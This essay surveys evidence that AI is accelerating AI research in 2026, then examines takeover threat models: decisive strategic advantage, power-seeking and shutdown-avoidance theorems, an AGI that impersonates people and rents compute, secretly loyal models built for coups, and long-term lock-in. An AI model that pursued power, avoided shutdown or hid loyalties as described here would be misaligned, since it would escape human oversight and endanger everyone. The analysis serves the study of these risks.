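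Another possibility is that progress jumped once, with Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026 that was much more capable than its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, which would still be an acceleration, but less than a doubling.

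A more general worry is that benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, while research often involves deciding what the task is. METR's *Notes* page summarises a March 2026 study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. This suggests that benchmarks overstate AI's ability, but the measured growth rate would be unaffected if the rejection rate stayed the same from year to year. Benchmarks would seriously overstate growth if AI were improving much faster at checkable tasks than at the rest of research, which is plausible because checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on.

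Anthropic has reasons to report both a larger and a smaller speedup. It is preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for rapid progress helps with that. However, its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it reaches when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. That gives it a reason to report a figure just under two. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from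 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low.

These objections make the "about twice" figure uncertain, but they do not eliminate the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecast Mowshowitz quotes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

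### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves about tenfold. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Capability depends on the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of training computing. If computing grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
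2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months the required speed-up is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

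Step 1 holds up well. Suppose that algorithms and training computing each improve threefold a year, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, or three years of progress at the old rate in one year. Real growth rates give similar answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for training as a whole. They also cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the stock of AI chips. If one company's training computing grows as fast as that stock, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 to double the overall rate.

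Step 2 is weaker because the answer depends heavily on the weight of labour. The next table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms and computing used to contribute equally to progress:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour, if its weight is 2/3 | Labour, if its weight is 1/2 | Labour, if its weight is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
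| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 23 | 111 |

One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, which would favour the last column. But 22 times is hard to believe, which suggests an earlier step is wrong. The mistake may be assuming that AI speeds up only labour. If AI also writes code that runs more experiments on the same chips, or helps people choose better experiments, researchers need not have become so much faster. Other causes may also have produced part of the doubling.

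Cotra finds support for the tenfold figure in informal reports by Anthropic's staff, who put the gain from internal models at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to similar surveys are badly calibrated. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so staff estimates are noisy but don't necessarily exaggerate AI's usefulness.

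The staff may also mean something weaker than Cotra does. She compares the speed-up to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, with meetings, reading and thinking all ten times as fast. Someone who produces ten times as much code might fall far short of that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies Cotra's standard, which it calls "serial labor acceleration", to an earlier figure. A fourfold acceleration means that the company would be equally happy to have no AI if its technical employees did four hours' work in every hour. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved even that.

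Counts of lines of code are more objective, but they have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July note listed on METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do. This gives some independent support for a labour speed-up of more than twofold, but the tenfold figure depends on Cotra's choice of weights and on the staff's impressions.

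### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

In September, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify their elasticity condition. They multiplied three quantities: how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much AI capability grows as algorithms improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one. On their calibration, this happens if a one-point gain on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and thought it had been rising recently.

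Both numbers are rough, partly because the calculation depends on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and there are no public data on that.

METR's doubling can be consistent with the 9%, because a loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. Suppose that every 1% improvement that people make leads, through better AI, to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total comes to 2%, so progress is twice as fast as without the loop, but it does not keep accelerating, because each further gain is half the size of the last. With a return of 9% against a threshold of 15%, each gain would be about 0.6 times the size of the last, and progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast. METR's figure is close to that. However, the later gains take time to arrive, and Anthropic's pace doubled within a year, so either the ratio is higher than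 0.6 or causes other than AI contributed to the doubling.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up gives another estimate of the return. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. If researchers went from no speed-up to a tenfold one over those 29 points, the return was about 8% per point, assuming that a point means the same on Anthropic's index as on Epoch's. That is slightly below the September estimate, even though tenfold is at the high end of what people believe. The comparison also overstates the return, because Cotra's figure covers only labour and the threshold concerns research productivity as a whole. But if the entire speed-up came in the last half of those points, the return was about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The return therefore depends as much on when AI became really useful to researchers as on how useful it is now.

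METR's findings do not settle this. Its main estimate compares two growth rates, and a single increase shows that progress sped up but not that it is still accelerating. Staff and computing power at the leading companies were also growing severalfold a year, so the measured pace was partly due to outside inputs. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

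Cotra warns in her essay's subtitle that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if acceleration compounds. Her third step can also be used to argue for a slowdown, because if AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace, the pace will fall back as soon as AI's usefulness improves more slowly.

The evidence is less independent than it looks, because METR carried out the assessment and employs both Cotra and Tom Cunningham, the calibration's lead author.

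### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a common measure for developers and a basis for shared safety standards, even though publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

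*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

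*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation for the break than the obvious suspicion that AI had started to improve pretraining. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model that ended this period, code-named Spud, arrived around March 2026, right at the break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit.

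OpenAI's figures fit this account. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The slow line, at 0.022 a year, takes more than three and a half years to fall by the same 0.08. Nearly all the progress before 2026 may therefore have come in the step to GPT-4, followed by a long stall. Recovery from such a stall would look like a dramatic acceleration with or without help from AI, so the factor of seven is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

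Loss also doesn't measure the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by reinforcement. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download and whose pretraining was equally good. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that evidence, about half of recent progress happened outside pretraining.

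The break in loss does not appear in two broader indexes of capability. On 5 December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that this may be partly because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to a Swedish news item, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A day earlier, Kaplan (2026) had published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it.

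Pachocki's forecast goes further than anything in the record so far. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, and closing that gap would take roughly five or six months at this year's pace. If the recovery is mostly catching up, it would slow down before then, so the next few models should help show whether gw is right.

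### Who chooses what to work on

People still choose most of the research directions, even at Anthropic. The share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August, but people supervised that work. The estimate also relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots about what good research looks like. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a company will hand over the easiest work first, so the next 25% of the research may take longer to hand over than the first.

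Models do less well on direct tests of research judgement. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found two newer models near chance and one below it. Models had improved a great deal at mathematics and programming in the meantime, so research judgement does not seem to improve automatically with those skills.

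The test covers safety research, where even experts often disagree, and requires a verdict before anyone has run an experiment. An AI that cannot tell which of two ideas is better can try both. This works well when each trial needs little computing power, as in making code run faster. But if each trial needs a large training run, an AI with poor judgement will run short of computing power.

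## Whether one system would gain unchecked control

Faster AI research does not by itself put anyone in charge. For one system to gain unchecked control, it would have to get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, and it or its owner would have to decide to do so.

### What a singleton is

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He uses it for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and gives that decision-maker at least two powers:

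- It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether the threat comes from inside or outside.
- It has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The definition is otherwise broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Bostrom even includes a moral code whose followers favour one another so reliably that everybody else finds it worthwhile to join. A singleton need not be oppressive, since a machine could enforce a few rules needed for security and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

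A world republic would be a singleton, but voters could still replace its leaders, because an election doesn't threaten the republic itself. The fear about AGI concerns an unbounded controller, which is a singleton that no other agent can check and whose pursuit of its goals has no built-in stopping point. An agent can have one of these properties without the other. A world dictator who wanted only a quiet life would be unchecked but would stop at some point. Courts and competitors can check a company even if its pursuit of profit has no stopping point.

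Outside checks limit the damage when things go wrong. If a country today adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A singleton would lack these checks because no independent country would exist outside it.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. He cited the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international organisations. The break-up of empires in the twentieth century makes this trend less clear, since it greatly increased the number of independent countries. He also described a faster route, in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up.

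### What a three-month lead is worth

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. How great they must be depends on the opposition. The online entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage, for example by destroying both civilisation and itself.

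Acceleration makes a given lead more valuable. Suppose that two companies are three months apart and that AI capability, on some measure, has been tripling every year. The leader's research speeds up when its AI reaches a certain level, and the rival gets to that level three months later. By then, the lead has grown as follows:

| Leader's new pace | Lead, in progress at the old pace | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
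|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 2 times as fast | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 10 times as fast | 2.5 years | 16 times |

The middle row is close to the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. If the rival now speeds up tenfold as well, the leader stays three months ahead by the calendar, which is equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the rival can't speed up, the gap after a year is more than nine years of such progress. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely for this reason. But the leader may not have long to use its advantage, because if progress levels off, a rival that has also accelerated catches up three months later.

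The leader would also have trouble speeding up alone. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. Until that point, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast.

A sixteenfold lead in AI doesn't mean a sixteenfold lead in power, either. Participants in the same discussion considered the claim that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them thought this figure was too high, because the team could steal, or take over only a crucial part of the economy, such as the armies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries,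 and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's property by force than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research could abruptly become the most important thing in the economy, in which case a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. This would have to come as a surprise, which it probably wouldn't now that governments and investors watch AI so closely.

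The reading group also debated whether Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, had a decisive advantage. Sceptics attributed much of the conquerors' success to European diseases and pointed out that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could find human allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a world war.

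The other case was the atomic bomb. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. The side with better technology seems to win most easily when its opponents are divided, sick or taken by surprise, and it may also choose not to use its advantage.

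### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Their exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means a very sudden takeoff in AI capability.

Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of the others within weeks or even faster, because an AI that rewrites its own code improves the inventor rather than just the inventor's tools. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which a little more uranium turned a chain reaction that died out into one that kept growing. The first project to pass that point would get far ahead even if its lead had been small.

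Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like this. Most of it consists of small improvements by many people, and good ideas spread because competitors hire each other's staff, copy each other's products and buy the same tools. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes tools, uses them to make better tools and plans to outgrow the whole industry. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, ran a similar laboratory in the 1960s, with the explicit strategy of building computer tools that would help it build better ones. It produced remarkable inventions, but other people turned most of them into products, and the laboratory never pulled far ahead of its competitors.

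Hanson also expected that AI systems that exchanged parts and knowledge with many others would beat systems that made everything themselves. Yudkowsky doubted that differently designed AIs could exchange much.

So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies train similar models by similar methods, with huge amounts of data and money, and no small project has overtaken them. Leaks can even help sustain the acceleration. In Burtsev's example, two laboratories amplify progress only by passing improvements to each other, so they take off together.

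However, Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once AI does the research, and no company has got that far. Leaks may also become rarer. A company whose researchers are mostly AI agents in its own data centres has fewer employees for competitors to hire, and it can keep its best model to itself. Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence because it might help other developers. Yudkowsky's timescale does look wrong, though, because training a successor takes months. This rules out a takeoff in days, but a decisive lead could still build up over a year or two.

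### Leads in 2026

Public results from 2026 show small gaps between the leading companies. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, the leading models all scored below 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both November 2026). Both companies found a way to make this jump at about the same time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind, and most of them come from China.

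Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same performance costs about half as much after three months. Falling costs help followers match the leader's earlier performance, but they also let the leader run far more copies of its newest model, so they do not clearly narrow the gap.

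Computing power is much less evenly distributed than ideas. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Even if algorithms spread freely, whoever owned the most chips could run the most AI researchers. A hardware lead would last longer than a software lead because a rival can't quickly copy a chip factory.

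These figures support Hanson's view, but they leave out the stronger models that companies have not released. This is a large omission, because a decisive lead would probably appear inside a company before anyone outside could measure it. The gaps between released models are also small only at the present pace of progress. At ten times that pace, a lag of a few months would equal several years of progress at today's rate.

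### From research to physical power

Even an enormous research lead would give a system control only if it could be turned into power over things and people. The newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests questions to ask about any route to domination, such as who could use it, what materials it needs, how long they would need to control the AI, and what could counter it. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, biological weapons need a laboratory, and cyberweapons need only a computer. A rogue employee who controlled a superintelligence for a few hours might therefore launch a cyberattack but could hardly build a nuclear bomb.

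In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) describes what an AGI's full independence from humans would look like. Robots under its control would staff the mines and factories that supply all their parts, and the system could defend itself against anyone who tried to shut it down. Tivy expects people to help build it because it would be profitable.

It seems plausible that one system would gain unchecked control, but it would take time. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company and on suppliers all over the world. A company with by far the best AI would still need electricity, spare parts and building permits from people who could refuse. Governments could seize its data centres, and nuclear powers could threaten to destroy them. While this remains true, rivals can check the leader by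 keeping control of something it can't do without, and they could do this together even if each was far behind in research.

The leader might avoid a fight by making other countries depend on it. If their banks, hospitals and armies ran on its models, cutting it off would hurt them at least as much as it would hurt the leader, so they would be unlikely to use this check on its power.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tries to describe the danger of AGI without assuming nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. The essay's AGI is still dangerous because it thinks fast, remembers everything and plans better than people do, but how dangerous it is depends on its surroundings. It couldn't do anything of interest from a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and it couldn't do much from one in seventeenth-century London. But in a world where people can rent computing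 power almost anonymously and do business by video call, it could impersonate people and pay others to act for it.

The essay concludes that society could improve people's odds in a conflict with machines even if nobody knew how to give machines safe goals. For instance, society could check who rents large numbers of chips or orders dangerous materials.

### Goals with no stopping point

A system that could take over might not try to, but one reason to expect that it would is that even a modest goal may never be finished. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to do so.

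Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure, after making the paperclips, that it has made 32, and that each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if the AI's only goal is to make the 32 paperclips, another check is always better than stopping.

The weak point is the condition that checking has no downside under the AI's goal. If the goal also penalised using resources, with a loss of 0.00001 for each check, the AI would stop after two checks. If the goal treated 99% as good enough, the AI wouldn't check at all. It is easy to describe a goal with a stopping point but harder to make sure an AI has one, because developers shape the behaviour of today's models through training and can't tell exactly what goals the models have learned.

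Bostrom's example also shows that an AI with a limited goal could still extend its reach widely. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use materials from elsewhere to build computers for better planning and defences around the region. Self-reproducing space probes would let it do this with little initial investment of resources, since it would only have to build the first one.

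### Whether most goals lead to power

The more general argument is that power helps with nearly any goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Whether an agent wants to make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, gets smarter, develops better technology and acquires resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent needs no feeling or urge to act this way. He remarks that people have no drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would cause trouble.

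Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the best possible plan earns from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer change. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the agent gives more weight to future rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

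Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, as it would be after a shutdown, has a power of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two random numbers. If it can choose among nine states, its power is 9/10.

Roughly, the main theorem is that if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with only the names of the states changed, then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many reward functions. For example, suppose an agent cares only about the long run and has to settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If ten different rewards are assigned in every possible way, one to each state, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the cases. In the other nine tenths,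 the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

This is far from a proof that AI would seize the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which care a lot about the future would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an AI that avoids shutdown is still far from wanting to disempower humanity. He says that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

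In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The second is surely correct, because any sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. The number of states in a model also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and real AI systems don't get their goals at random.

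Turner later warned that the theory gives an unrealistic picture of training, because rewards are used to adjust a model and need not become its goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents act optimally and found a similar tendency in many kinds of decision-making, provided that changing the settings can easily redirect the decisions towards other outcomes. This result is more general, but it still concerns most possible settings, and training does not choose settings at random.

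Gallow grants in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI's desires might be random, but still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. In any single decision between two actions, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds only three biases in such an agent: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. He also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

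The third bias partly restores the argument that Gallow weakens. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among nine. Each of the ten plans is equally likely to be the best, but nine of them begin with the second door. If acquiring technology or money works like the second door, most plans will start with it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows why "more power" often has no clear meaning until one knows what an agent wants. With ten possible outcomes, an agent might have to choose between two abilities:

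- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally.

Which ability is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates one will rule out the bad one, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. Raising the chance of one good outcome to 25% would instead leave it with about a 92% chance of getting an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise that outcome's chance to 25%, because ruling out another outcome would give it only an 11% chance.

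Almost every agent that maximises expected utility would want absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would set back its goals too much. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of near-total control, and much less useful when an agent has many strong rivals and trying to seize power is risky.

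The arguments about leads and about goals are thus connected. As long as several companies and countries can check each other, an AI has reasons to cooperate even if its goals are bad. A decisive strategic advantage would remove both its reasons to cooperate and the obstacles to pursuing those goals. So an AI's good behaviour among rivals is weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

Thorstad gives one piece of evidence that the system's goals might not be bad. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that language models understand human values far better than the machines in the classic thought experiments, but a model's answers in conversation are weaker evidence of what it would do if it controlled the world. Tarsney adds that the probability need not be high to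 matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Control by a few people

People sometimes want power whatever the theorems imply about machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Until now, anyone who wanted to do this has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse to go along. If AI can do their work, their refusal no longer matters. The authors see three main dangers:

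- Loyalty to a leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow orders even when the orders are illegal.
- Secret loyalties. Somebody who helps to train a model could make it secretly loyal to them. It would seem to obey the law until an army or a government depended on it, and it could pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build.
- Exclusive access. A few people at a company or in a government could have the only AI that is outstanding at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

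The arithmetic about leads applies most directly to exclusive access. If the best internal model is two and a half years ahead of everyone else's, measured at the old pace of progress, the few people who can use it have an advantage that no faction in an ordinary coup has had.

A coup in one country does not create a singleton, because the new rulers would still need a decisive strategic advantage over all other countries. But if they took over a country with a large share of the world's computing power, they would start with factories, an army and perhaps nuclear weapons. An AI acting alone would have to acquire these from people who might resist. World control therefore looks easier for such rulers to gain than for the AI, at least until robots can run the supply chain.

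The risk of a coup also complicates the hope that obedient AI would be safe. Good wanted a machine docile enough to stay under control, but someone planning a coup would want a docile machine too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups no matter who gives the order, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. Each additional group with access could misuse the systems or let them leak, but sharing would shorten the lead that any one group could exploit.

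## Whether a dominant system could rule for millions of years

A system that gained control of the world could later lose it. To have an even chance of ruling for a million years, it would need to keep its risk of losing power to about 1 in 1.4 million per year or less. The Communists ruled Russia for 74 years. If their regime was typical of dictatorships, the usual risk is closer to 1 in 74 per year, which is about 20,000 times higher.

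Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that AGI would make this possible. Their argument has three parts:

1. *Storage.* People could preserve detailed goals for as long as they liked without losing any information.
2. *Execution.* Institutions made up of AI systems could pursue those goals competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the goals themselves told them to stop.
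3. *Defence.* If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could prevent disruption for at least millions of years.

They call an institution in this position a "dominant institution". It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and its stored goal could simply be to keep holding elections.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a well-funded group that wanted to build such an institution eventually could, and that human-level AI would be enough. They say much less about whether anyone would want to, and they accept that almost nobody might choose to create an institution they couldn't later change. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid and the argument about execution less certain. They are most confident that such an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because a ruler could survive that long even if all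 progress stopped. Leaving aliens aside, they think even a trillion-year society is more likely than not possible, though they claim only that the arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

### Storing a goal

For most of history, people passed on their values by word of mouth, and every generation changed them a little. Writing preserves more but still leaves out much. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people will instead be able to store a whole mind and ask it questions. This could be a human brain copied into a computer, or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with an institution's founders.

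Such a mind is a very long string of digits. Hardware faults occasionally change a digit, and error correction restores it. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the digit that most of them share. More efficient codes need only modest extra storage. A computer can protect its calculations similarly by doing each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million. These methods work because digits are discrete, so a repaired digit is exactly right, whereas every copy of an analogue recording adds some noise.

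Error correction can't help if an earthquake destroys the whole building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year. If nobody rebuilds them, the chance that even one is left after a thousand years is about 1 in 2,300. If the institution replaces every lost site by the end of the year, it loses everything only if all ten are destroyed in the same year. The chance of that at any time in a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. Repair therefore matters far more than the number of copies. The calculation assumes that disasters strike the sites independently, which is reasonable for earthquakes but not for a world war or deliberate sabotage.

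### Following the goal

Preserving a goal doesn't make anyone follow it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, and its text survives without errors, but the state still imprisoned people for what they said.

Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem would be easier for a dominant institution. It would need only human-level systems, and it could accept goals that differed slightly from its founders' own. It could also spend years testing each system, because it could forbid everyone else from using less trustworthy AI in the meantime. But it would have these advantages only once it was dominant. Companies and governments would have to build the AI that made it dominant while they were still competing. If they failed to give that AI the goals they intended, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI with unintended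 goals would end up ruling.

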